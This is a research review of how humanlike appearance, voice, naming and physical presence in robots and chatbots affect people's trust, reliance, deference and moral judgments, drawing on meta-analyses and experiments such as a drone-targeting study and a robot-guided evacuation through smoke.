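# Humanlike appearance and voice in AI systems: effects on trust and moral judgment

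## What counts as humanlike, and how trust in a machine is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems give people advice about health, money, work and private life, and they can deliver the same advice in several forms. For example, a system that recommends showing a mole to a doctor may display the recommendation as text in a chat window or speak it over the phone in a synthetic voice. An avatar, which is an animated or photorealistic figure on a screen, may deliver it with a look of concern, or a robot may say it from across the room. Psychologists, communication researchers and roboticists study whether the form changes what people do with the advice and what they believe about the machine that gave it.

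Critics of humanlike design fear that a face or a voice leads people to expect too much of a machine, or to see a mind where there may be none. Phillips and de Visser (2026) review these warnings in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, but also cite evidence that seeing a robot as humanlike can help people work with it. Both claims need clearly defined terms before anyone can test them.

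### Features of the machine and beliefs of the user

Phillips and de Visser reasonably object that researchers use "anthropomorphism" to mean both how far a machine's makers designed it to resemble a person and how far its users attribute human qualities to it. In their hypothetical example, a robot with eyes backs away when someone approaches. The same design leads one onlooker to conclude that the robot is frightened and another that it is politely making room, while an engineer who knows that the eyes play no part in its vision may attribute nothing human to it.

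In this report, a humanlike cue is any feature that makes a machine resemble a person, and anthropomorphism is only the user's attribution of human qualities to the machine. Without this distinction, "anthropomorphism raises trust" could mean that adding a face raises trust, which a designer can use, or that people who already see robots as persons tend to trust them, which would be little evidence about the effect of faces. Some instruments don't separate the two. For example, the Godspeed questionnaire, a set of rating scales for robots, has an anthropomorphism scale that mixes items about appearance with items about attributed qualities.

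Humanlike cues come in at least six kinds. Appearance covers face, skin and body shape. Voice covers accent, pitch, emotional tone and whether the system speaks at all. Movement includes gesture and gaze. Physical presence means that the machine shares a room with the user. Conversational manner includes a personal name, small talk and the use of "I". Finally, a system can use the identity of a known person through a digital replica, a computer-generated imitation of that person's face, body or voice. Unlike a generic face, a replica carries over whatever trust the user already had in the real person.

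Experiments often change several of these cues at once. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, compared how people treated two robots. The Nao, a small humanoid with a head, arms and legs, greeted participants in English. The iRobot Create, a disc on wheels, beeped. Fraune combined the cues on purpose, because earlier work suggested that people are less accepting of a robot whose form and behaviour don't match. That was sensible, but if people treat the Nao better, nobody can tell whether the head, the legs or the speech made the difference.

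The alternative is to vary the cues separately. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes an experiment with eight versions of a chatbot, covering every combination of a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or "bot#156", and a friendly or machinelike way of communicating. Such designs need more participants, but they can reveal interactions between cues that a bundled design hides. According to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), earlier tests found that nonverbal cues such as typing indicators and delayed replies made a chatbot seem less human on their own, but more human when the chatbot also had a personal identity or a chatty style. So one cannot estimate the effect of a full avatar by adding up the effects of its parts.

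### Trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) takes this definition from earlier work on automation. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a system's advice, following a robot or handing over a task. Trust and reliance can differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. People may also express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

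Critics of humanlike design worry about three outcomes. Over-trust is trusting or relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. Over-attribution is crediting a system with mental states, responsibility or moral standing beyond what the evidence supports. Deference is adopting the system's judgment over one's own when the two conflict. Each can occur without the others. A driver can follow a navigation app's wrong directions without thinking the app has feelings, and a child can feel sorry for a toy robot without being willing to take its advice.

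Greater trust in a machine is not necessarily bad. Ullrich and colleagues describe paper-mill operators in 1988 who lost the benefit of automated controllers because they refused to trust them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. If a friendly voice had made the teams slightly more trusting, it might well have raised their scores. A questionnaire showing that users trust the humanlike version more is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is right.

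The standard of reliability is sometimes open to dispute. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine being on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an enjoyable excursion and a dull drive to a village from which they could check on the cat. The robot did its job until the fourth week, then failed three days in a row. Participants checked less and less as the successes mounted, and Ullrich and colleagues offer this as a model of how over-trust develops. One might disagree, because skipping a check after three good weeks is a reasonable bet about the robot, though perhaps a poor one when the cat could go unfed.

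Measurements of trust are easier to interpret when the experimenter controls the error rate. In an invented example, an adviser gives yes-or-no recommendations on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. One group of users reads the recommendations as plain text, and another gets the same recommendations from a friendly talking face.

| Invented figures | Plain version | Humanlike version |
|---|---|---|
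| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| All advice accepted (of 100) | 80 | 90 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong advice accepted) | 40% | 70% |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 84 | 82 |

On a yes-or-no question, a user who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. Users of the plain version therefore get 84 answers right, 72 by accepting correct advice and 12 by rejecting wrong advice. Users of the humanlike version get 82 right, 76 by accepting correct advice and 6 by rejecting wrong advice. A company that tracked only acceptance would see it rise from 80 to 90 and conclude that the face was a success.

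A humanlike face can improve users' results overall if the adviser is accurate enough. Suppose the face still raises users' acceptance of right advice from 90% to 95% and of wrong advice from 40% to 70%, but the adviser is now right in 95 cases out of 100. With the face, users then gain nearly five right answers and lose one and a half. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 86%. Over-reliance with the face is 70% whatever the adviser's accuracy, so a high rate of over-reliance does not by itself show that a cue leaves people worse off on average. It shows that they have little protection when the system fails, which may matter most where a single failure could be fatal. The invented users are also worse at telling good advice from bad with the face than without it. Perception researchers call this a loss of sensitivity and distinguish it from response bias, which is a general readiness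 to say yes.

These figures don't measure deference, because nobody recorded what the users thought before they saw the advice. A person who accepts a wrong answer may have held it already. Most experimenters now therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask again. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It yields two useful measures. The first is how often users who began wrong switched when the AI was right. The second is how often users who began right kept their answer when the AI was wrong, and a low score on it indicates harmful deference. The studies are limited, however, because 20 of the 22 recruited novices, often for tasks in which they had no stake, and about a third only simulated the AI.

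This scheme is hard to apply to advice on personal and moral questions, which, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, may have no single correct answer. Researchers cannot count errors, but they can still measure how far people move towards the advice, and they can give two groups opposite advice on the same dilemma to see whether each follows it. Over-attribution is even harder to score because it depends on what mental life, if any, a machine has, and there is no established answer to compare people's judgments against.

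### Four theories of what the cues do

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves proposed that people automatically treat computers as social actors, applying the rules they apply to each other without believing that the machine is a person. Their publisher, CSLI Publications, puts the claim strongly, describing interactions with computers as "identical to real social relationships". The theory's explanation is that only living things behaved socially for most of human history, so the brain has not evolved a separate response to machines that do. The theory predicts that people will trust a polite machine as much as a polite person, and that knowing it is a machine will do little to prevent this. For moral judgment, it suggests that people will also be courteous to machines, feel obligations to them and blame them.

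The best-known evidence is a 1994 experiment on politeness. A computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own performance. The ten students who then rated the tutor on that same computer gave it higher marks than the ten who rated it on an identical machine in another room (5.6 against 4.5), much as people soften their criticism face to face. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found ratings of 5.7 in both groups, an effect size of −0.03. An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

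Heyselaar chose her sample to detect a medium effect, so she could have missed a small one. She also notes that participants today may assume that all computers share data, in which case both groups may have been polite. She herself thinks that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts this explanation and expects the effect to hold for chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give far more social cues. The explanation preserves the theory for newer technology but contradicts Reeves and Nass's claim that experience should make no difference.

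*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine partner of equal performance. Trust did not differ significantly between the two, though the evidence that it was equal was strong only for trusting behaviour and ambiguous for trust ratings. However, people felt less bound by moral standards towards machines and credited them with less agency and responsibility. These results support the social-actors theory more for trust than for moral responses. The review compared machines with people, so it leaves open whether giving a machine a face changes either. One hint that it might is that machines were significantly less likeable than people when the two looked different, but not when their appearances matched.

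Nass and Reeves described a response common to everyone, but Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three factors to explain why anthropomorphism varies. The first is how readily a thing brings to mind what the observer knows about people, and eyes and voices can prompt this. The second is the need to understand and predict. People shown a video of two dogs, for example, ascribed more human qualities to the less predictable one. The third is the need for company. The theory therefore predicts that the same avatar will affect a lonely or puzzled user more than a contented one who knows how the system works. The theory bears on trust indirectly. Once people see a machine as humanlike, it can influence them socially, and they may also hold it responsible for its actions and think it deserves moral care.

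The first factor does not always have the expected effect. Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, showed 99 students a video of either a humanoid or a non-humanoid robot holding the same conversation in the same voice. The students ascribed more humanlike traits to the non-humanoid robot. Crowell and colleagues suspect that size explains this, because the humanoid was under two feet tall and may have looked like a toy, while the other robot was about five feet tall. The study was designed to isolate one cue, but the robots differed in both shape and size, so it also has the problem of bundled cues.

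Neither account separates the different kinds of mind a person might see in a machine. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 surveys comparing 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet, on capacities such as pain, planning and self-control. The ratings fell along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). Judgments about who deserves punishment for causing a death correlated with agency (r = 0.82), while reluctance to harm a character correlated with experience (r = 0.85). In ethical terms, agency makes a character a moral agent, who can deserve blame, and experience makes it a moral patient, whom others can wrong.

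This theory makes more specific predictions about machines than the others do. People should blame a machine more when cues suggest it can plan, and show it more concern when cues suggest it can feel. The theory doesn't address trust, though one might guess that people will take advice more readily from something that seems able to think. The evidence is limited, since only one of the 13 characters was a machine. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017) also objects that the two dimensions may describe how people sort beings, such as dogs and robots, but not how they divide up mental life itself.

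All three theories imply that the more humanlike a machine is, the more people will generally respond to it as they would to a person. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed a different pattern in a 1970 essay, which appeared in an authorised English translation as *The Uncanny Valley* (2012). He proposed that affinity for a robot rises with its likeness to a person, drops sharply when the likeness is close but imperfect, and recovers only near full realism. His example was a prosthetic hand that looks real until someone shakes it and feels its cold, limp grip. He also proposed that movement deepens the drop, and he advised designers to aim for the first peak, at a moderate likeness. Mori wrote about affinity, not trust, so the common inference that people will also trust an eerie face less assumes that trust follows liking. Researchers have since pooled many studies to look for the drop in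 affinity.

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, connected Mori's idea to mind perception. They showed people a short video of Kaspar, a childlike robot, filmed either from the front, with its face visible, or from behind, where only wiring showed. Seeing the face raised average unease from 1.32 to 1.77 on a five-point scale, a medium effect (roughly 0.65), though most viewers were still barely uneasy. It also raised perceived experience but left perceived agency roughly unchanged. In a second experiment, which involved no face, people who read about a supercomputer that could feel hunger and fear rated their unease at 3.27, compared with 1.22 for an ordinary powerful computer. Together with the earlier survey, these results suggest that a humanlike face could make people like a machine less and hesitate more to harm it, without changing how much they blame it.

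## What pooled studies find about human likeness, liking and trust

The theories disagree about whether people will like a machine more as it becomes more humanlike, and single experiments seldom settle the question because many are small. In a meta-analysis, researchers convert the results of the studies they can find on a question to a common scale and average them, usually giving larger studies more weight. The scale may be d, g (d corrected for small samples) or a correlation, r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An r of 0.1 corresponds to a d of about 0.2, and an r of 0.3 to a d of about 0.6.

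Averaging studies reduces chance errors but not errors the studies share. If a hundred experiments ask students whether they would trust a robot in a video, the average will be a precise estimate of students' answers but poor evidence about whether anyone would let the robot look after a parent. If researchers tend not to publish experiments in which a face made no difference, the published average will be too high. Analysts can look for warning signs, such as small studies that report larger effects than big ones, but they can't recover the missing results.

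### Humanlike robots and trust

Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch pooled 187 effects from 78 robot studies with about 6,000 participants and found that humanlike design had a medium positive effect overall. That average covers many outcomes, from how intelligent a robot seems to how people behave around it. According to TU Berlin's *Friend or Tool* (2021), the researchers found no evidence that humanlike robots seemed safer or that people performed joint tasks better with them.

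Humanlike design consistently helped with social robots, such as those in care and education, but results were mixed for robots used as tools, as in industry. Roesler suggests that a humanlike look can disguise what these robots are for and so reduce trust. Humanlike features worked best when they served the task, for example when a robot's eye movements signalled what it was processing. Trust based on such a cue may be well founded, because the cue, unlike painted-on eyes, gives people accurate information about the machine.

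*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) separated a robot's performance, such as its reliability and false alarms, from its attributes, which included human likeness but also personality and distance from the user. In correlational studies, trust was moderately related to performance (r = 0.34) and hardly at all to attributes (r = 0.03). Squaring these correlations shows that performance accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in trust and attributes for roughly 0.1%.

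In the experiments, performance had an effect of d = 0.71 and attributes an effect of d = 0.47. The performance effect is close to the correlational result, since an r of 0.34 corresponds to a d of about 0.72. The attributes effect is much larger than the correlational result, where an r of 0.03 corresponds to a d of only 0.06. Perhaps experimenters chose robots that contrasted more sharply than the ones in the correlational studies. The analysis supports the common view that performance matters more than appearance, but the experimental evidence for this is limited because the performance estimate comes from just two studies, against eight for attributes.

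Hancock and colleagues could not separate human likeness from the other attributes. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, came closer by pooling 44 comparisons of trust in more humanlike and more machinelike versions of a robot or on-screen agent, with 4,147 participants in total. The average effect was small, with an r between 0.14 and 0.17, or a d of about 0.3. Some studies reported only that a result was not significant, without a figure. Counting those results as zero gives an r of 0.14, and leaving them out gives 0.17.

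| Cue | Effects pooled | r, unreported results counted as zero | r, unreported results left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Voice | 8 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Facial expression and gaze | 6 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Movement | 8 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Language | 7 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Appearance had the smallest effect on trust, and its confidence interval includes zero. This is surprising because much of the worry about humanlike design concerns looks. Xu and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that some of the robots were eerie and that people may take a machinelike look as a sign of objectivity. They also suggest that voice made little difference because synthetic voices now sound so human that the two conditions were similar. The order of the top three cues is uncertain because it depends on how the unreported results are treated. Effects were smaller in samples recruited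 from universities, so experiments on students may understate how strongly the wider public responds.

For children, the evidence tentatively points the other way. Across 20 studies, children aged 3 to 17 had slightly less trust in the competence of more humanlike robots. Human likeness made no clear difference to social trust, such as willingness to tell the robot a secret. The result for competence appeared only when the researchers analysed the two kinds of trust together. They had also classed robots that made mistakes as more humanlike, which is an awkward choice when the outcome is trust in competence. The studies were also far too small. A typical one had roughly a one-in-nine chance of detecting an effect of that size, and would have needed nearly 500 children per group to raise that chance to 80%.

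### Does the robot have to be in the room?

Xu and colleagues found that humanlike cues raised trust more in studies where the robot was physically present. But this comparison is between separate studies, which may also have differed in other ways, such as the task.

Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different*, pooled 34 studies, all of which compared the same type of robot in person and on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how humanlike people thought the robot was, how far people felt they were in the company of a social being, or how engaged they were. Esterwood and colleagues conclude that researchers can reasonably use depicted robots in place of physical ones.

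That conclusion seems too strong. The estimate for engagement, for example, was r = −0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.04, which is compatible with anything from a large difference to none. Results also varied widely between studies, so presence may well matter for some tasks and not for others. Trust was not among the three outcomes, so the analysis doesn't contradict what Xu and colleagues found.

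### Chatbots

Designers can make a text-based chatbot seem more human by giving it a name, a chatty style or a sense of humour. Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, pooled 800 effects of such cues from 142 papers with 41,642 participants. The average effect was small (g = 0.36, confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44). This is close to what Xu and colleagues found for trust in robots, though Klein's average also covers attitudes, feelings, rapport and behaviour. She also searched for unpublished studies, which should reduce the bias from missing null results. Her analysis covers only text, so it doesn't measure the effect of giving the same chatbot a voice or an avatar.

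The effect on trust may also depend on culture. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot adoption, reports that anthropomorphism is more strongly related to trust in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and that the relationship weakens as individualism increases. Studies of adoption often measure anthropomorphism by asking users how human a chatbot seems. In those studies, people who already trust a chatbot may come to see it as more human, so the relationship may run in either direction.

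### The uncanny valley

A small average gain could hide the sharp drop that Mori predicted for machines that look almost human. Two meta-analyses have looked for this drop, with apparently conflicting results. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*, found a large effect, g = 1.01, from 247 effects in 72 studies. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants and found no drop.

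Most of the conflict comes from what the participants looked at. Diel and colleagues included any experiment that tested for an uncanny valley, and many of those used images made for the purpose. Some experiments distorted the features or proportions of a face, which gave an effect of g = 1.46. Others morphed one picture into another in steps, say from a robot to a person (g = 0.94). The intermediate pictures in a morph can contain ghostly artefacts, and nobody designed them to be appealing, so people may dislike them for reasons that have little to do with human likeness. Distorted or otherwise altered animals produced a larger effect than either (g = 1.94). Much of what these experiments measure may therefore be a dislike of things that look wrong, human or not, which isn't evidence that people dislike near-human machines as such.

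The results also depend on which pictures are morphed. Morphing studies that found no uncanny valley blended faces of the same shape, such as a person and a matching avatar, while those that found one blended a person with something like a robot, a cartoon or an animal. Diel and colleagues suspect that the matched faces covered too narrow a range of human likeness to include the valley. Alternatively, well-proportioned avatars may not fall into it.

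Almost half of the effects came from studies that showed pictures or videos of different robots, characters and people (g = 1.20). These images are more realistic, but they usually differed in lighting, expression and camera angle as well as in human likeness. In the three studies that standardised such details, the pooled effect was 0.82 and not significant. It was based on only four effects, and its interval (−0.12 to 1.77) is too wide for the result to support the uncanny valley or count much against it.

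The headline figure also combines the two sides of the valley. Under Mori's hypothesis, liking should fall from mechanical robots to androids, then rise from androids to real people. The rise was more than twice as large as the fall (1.34 against 0.64), but people may simply prefer people to androids, which would produce the rise without any valley. The fall is the distinctive part of the hypothesis, and it was a medium effect.

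The estimate of 1.01 may be too high, because small studies tended to report larger effects. That estimate excludes two outliers. With them included, the average effect across all 249 results was 0.95, and it fell to 0.68 when Diel and colleagues removed the 66 least precise results. They also had to leave out 26 otherwise eligible studies that gave too little information, mainly about results that were not significant. However, the pattern of p-values in the published studies looked like that of a real effect. People probably do react badly to some almost-human faces, though less strongly than the estimate of 1.01 implies.

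Mara and colleagues included only robots that exist, seen in person or in photographs and videos, and excluded morphs and avatars. All the studies used the Godspeed questionnaire to rate how humanlike and how likeable the robot was. Liking rose with human likeness and then levelled off about three quarters of the way up the scale. However, hardly any robots scored that high. A third of the ratings concerned the Nao, the small humanoid in Fraune's experiment, and the median score for human likeness was 2.61 on a scale that usually ran from 1 to 5. Mara and colleagues acknowledge that their data can therefore neither confirm nor reject a drop in liking in that range.

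The questionnaire may also have missed a drop. Diel and colleagues found that ratings of positive qualities, such as likeability, were the worst at detecting the drop from mechanical robots to androids. An eerie android can still seem more lifelike and familiar than a machine with a novel design. Even with more androids in the sample, the drop might not have shown up unless participants had also rated how eerie they were.

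Among the robots they are likely to meet, people generally like more humanlike designs better. Mara and colleagues' results don't cover photorealistic avatars, for which the pooled evidence comes mostly from experiments on still or animated images.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Most of this evidence is what people say about machines. Hancock and colleagues noted that researchers had measured trust in robots almost exclusively with a questionnaire given once, after a single interaction.

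In analyses that cover both, people's ratings of a machine often don't match how they behave towards it. Roesler and her co-authors found that people could rate humanlike robots as more intelligent or likeable without working any better with them. In the uncanny valley studies, trust measures as a group showed a significant effect, but the amount of money people entrusted to a robot in an investment game did not. In the review by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on machines about as much as on human partners but rated the machines as less competent.

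Behaviour is not always harder to shift than people's ratings. Zhou and colleagues also found that people were markedly less generous towards machines, for instance when dividing money in economic games. Esterwood and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis in which a robot's physical presence improved objectively measured outcomes but not people's ratings.

The pooled figures also don't separate well-placed trust from over-trust, so the small rise that Xu and colleagues found could be either.

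## Laboratory experiments with robots: who follows bad advice

Experimenters can tell over-trust from well-placed trust only if the robot gives bad advice or participants have first watched it fail. In such experiments, people often make mistakes by following the robot. But most of these experiments used only one robot, so they can't show that its human likeness persuaded anyone. Testing that requires giving some participants the same advice from a less humanlike machine.

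### A robot that guesses

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of possible targets for about two thirds of a second each. Four carried an enemy symbol and four a symbol for civilian allies. Participants then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

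The robot agreed with participants in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of the correct answer. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Participants didn't know that the robot's opinions were random, and they never learned whether their own answers were right.

In the first experiment, 66 people interacted with a life-sized humanoid robot in the room and 69 with a projection of it at the same size. Both versions talked, gestured and made facial expressions. Participants kept their answer 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed, but changed it 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. In 61.9% of cases where it disagreed, they made the opposite decision about firing from the one their first answer implied. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8% were right, which is little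 better than chance.

If people began equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, these figures also give a rough estimate of the two measures of reliance described earlier. Out of 100 disagreements, participants would have started with about 72 right answers and given up 38 of them, and started with 28 wrong answers and corrected 20. They were more willing to drop a wrong answer (about 72% of the time) than a right one (about 53%), but they gave up more right answers than they corrected wrong ones because they started with many more right answers.

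Putting the robot in the room made no detectable difference, although participants rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86 on a five-point scale). The robot's disagreement had an effect of 5.29, while the confidence interval for the additional effect of its presence ran from −1.44 to 1.20 on the same scale. Presence therefore mattered far less than disagreement, but it could still have had a moderate effect in either direction.

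The second experiment is more useful here because it varied how humanlike the robots were. Holbrook and colleagues ran it online with 423 people and three virtual robots.

| Machine | How it gave its opinion | Answers changed when it disagreed | Rated human likeness (1 to 5) | Rated intelligence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | Speech, facial expressions and gestures | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
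| Talking non-humanoid | The same speech from a motionless machine with a camera | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Quiet non-humanoid | A text box on the same motionless machine | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

People again deferred often. Across the three machines, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% when the machine disagreed with them. The second figure is puzzling, because accuracy would have been about 45% if people had dropped right and wrong answers equally often, and Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to drop right ones. The true loss may therefore have been somewhat smaller than 24 points, though still large.

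People changed their answers slightly more often for the talking machine without a humanoid body than for the one with it, so the body added nothing. Talking may have added a little. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike interaction modestly raises trust, and their statistical test supports this. However, the test compares the effect of disagreement with that of agreement, so it also includes the rounds in which the machine agreed and people hardly ever changed their minds. The disagreements alone are less convincing. In those rounds, the gaps between the talking machines and the quiet one were 2.8 and 3.8 percentage points, and with roughly 850 disagreements per group, chance could easily produce a gap of four.

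The experiment may also understate the effect of human likeness. The quiet machine had explained the task aloud at the start, so all three groups heard a voice. Ratings of human likeness differed by only 0.3 points between the most and least humanlike machines. A comparison with anonymous text might have shown a bigger difference.

Participants would have found it hard to work out in 12 rounds that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they could have, because it disagreed with them half the time. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time and an excellent robot is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in about a third of rounds, or four out of 12 on average. A robot that guesses will disagree in six on average. Six disagreements are only about twice as likely with the guessing robot as with the excellent one, so a participant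 who started out confident in the robot had little reason to change their mind.

Most participants seem to have started out confident in the machine. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. In the first experiment, those who changed their answers had initially been 49% confident in them on average, compared with 66% for those who didn't. Given what they believed about the machine, switching when unsure was sensible. Their mistake was to assume that an untested machine was good at the task, and they assumed this about as readily of a box with a camera as of a humanoid.

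### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known demonstration of over-trust in a robot, described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), used a machine that hardly looked human. A brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. With some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. While the volunteer sat reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer came out, the robot was lit up in red and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The door they had come in by, which had exit signs, was in another direction.

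In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues report that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it get lost minutes before. The researchers then tested more obvious failures on another 16 people. They told some that the robot had broken down, and had it point others into a dark room blocked by furniture. Most people shown the dark room still didn't leave the way they had come in. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018), Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of 29 people followed or stayed with the robot after it had failed in some way, and that all 13 people followed it when it had not failed.

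These results are not evidence about human likeness, because everyone met the same robot and nobody got the same directions from a lit arrow or a loudspeaker. Some of the participants who explained their choice mentioned the robot's illuminated sign, which suggests that the job stated on the sign influenced their trust more than the robot's shape did.

Following the robot was also not obviously foolish in the main experiment. A robot that is bad at finding a meeting room might still know where the exits are, and the building did have an exit at the back. The dark room is better evidence of over-trust, but few participants were tested with it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have guessed that they were safe, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to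 follow it to finish the experiment.

Participants' own reports did not settle whether they followed the robot because they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues report that 81% said following the robot meant they trusted it, but suspect that people inferred this from what they had just done. The drone study could have the same problem. Participants who thought the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that they were responding to its apparent competence. But participants rated its intelligence after the task, and someone who has just followed a robot several times has a reason to call it intelligent.

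In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of two virtual mazes and choose before each one whether to use a robot guide. In one version, 106 participants could earn a $1 bonus for getting out quickly. After the robot failed in the first maze, the share who said they trusted it fell by 53%, but the share who used it fell by only 30%. Some said a poor guide was better than none, and others were curious. The researchers had expected people to abandon the robot, because people had done so online.

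In the other version, 129 participants imagined an emergency that they would survive only by getting out in time. In the first maze, 70% accepted the robot's help, compared with 85% in the bonus version. After one failure, use of the robot fell by half, and reported trust fell about as much. The robot in the emergency version also had arms and a sign, so the imagined emergency may not fully explain the differences between the two versions.

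Wagner and colleagues describe another simulation that was much closer to the experiment in the real building. A robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room, an emergency broke out, and the robot offered to guide the person out. Here too, people who had seen it get lost trusted and followed it much less. So the same sort of failure made people less willing to follow a virtual robot but not a physical one.

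There are several possible explanations for this, and no experiment has separated them. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real danger may make people keener to hand over responsibility, even to a robot. That could explain why people followed the robot when they saw smoke, but not why those who said they didn't feel in danger did too. Perhaps people find it harder to walk away from a robot in front of them than to decline its help on a screen. Or perhaps people thought more about the robot's record in the simulations because they were explicitly asked whether they wanted its help, whereas in the hallway the robot simply pointed.

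Researchers have also made little attempt to repeat the result. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner knew of only one evacuation experiment outside his own group that used a physical robot and human participants. About 12% of the evacuees in that experiment followed the robot's guidance. The two situations were quite different, since a person in a crowd can follow other people, but the contrast with 26 out of 26 is a reason not to assume that everyone in a real fire would follow a robot.

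### Odd requests from a robot in the room

If physical presence explains the difference between the hallway and the simulations, it should matter elsewhere too. *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge et al., 2011) tested this by having a humanoid robot ask people to move books, either in the room or on live video. People cooperated with ordinary requests in both cases, but they were more likely to follow a request to put books in the rubbish bin when the robot was physically there.

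Holbrook and colleagues found no such advantage for their physical robot. The results may differ because the two robots asked for different things. The drone operators wanted to know which symbol an image had carried, and a robot's presence gives them no information about that. Putting books in a bin is more like doing a favour, and people find favours harder to refuse face to face. If this explanation is right, a robot's presence makes people more compliant without increasing their trust in its judgment. It would also help explain the hallway result if politeness played a part there.

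The book experiment used the same humanoid in both conditions, so it measured the effect of presence, not human likeness. An experiment by Salem and colleagues, cited by Robinette and colleagues, also did not test the effect of human likeness. It found that people carried out a robot's unusual requests even after the robot had made errors.

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only three of 16 people on their own did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. The samples were small, but the results count against the idea that a robot's physical presence is enough to make most people comply. They also suggest that experiments that test people one at a time could understate the risk in places where people move about in groups.

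### Names, voices and faces

The discussion paper *Overtrusting robots* argues that humanlike robots invite a different kind of trust than, say, a robot arm in a car factory does. Testing this requires machines that do the same job but differ in their humanlike cues.

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a self-driving car, and some had the same self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a woman's recorded voice. The voice read nearly the same script that the experimenter read aloud to people in the plain self-driving car. Near the end of the drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the car. Iris's passengers reacted more calmly, judging by their heart rates and by how startled they looked on video (d = 0.68), but they didn't report significantly more trust than people in the plain self-driving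 car.

This experiment shows that a name and a voice can change how people react, and many people cite it as evidence that anthropomorphism increases trust. But a passenger can stay calm without relying on the machine. Iris never gave bad advice or made a mistake that a passenger could have corrected, and the crash was practically unavoidable, so the experiment can't show whether the calm was misplaced. A passenger relaxed by a pleasant voice might be slower to grab the wheel in an emergency, but Waytz and colleagues didn't test that.

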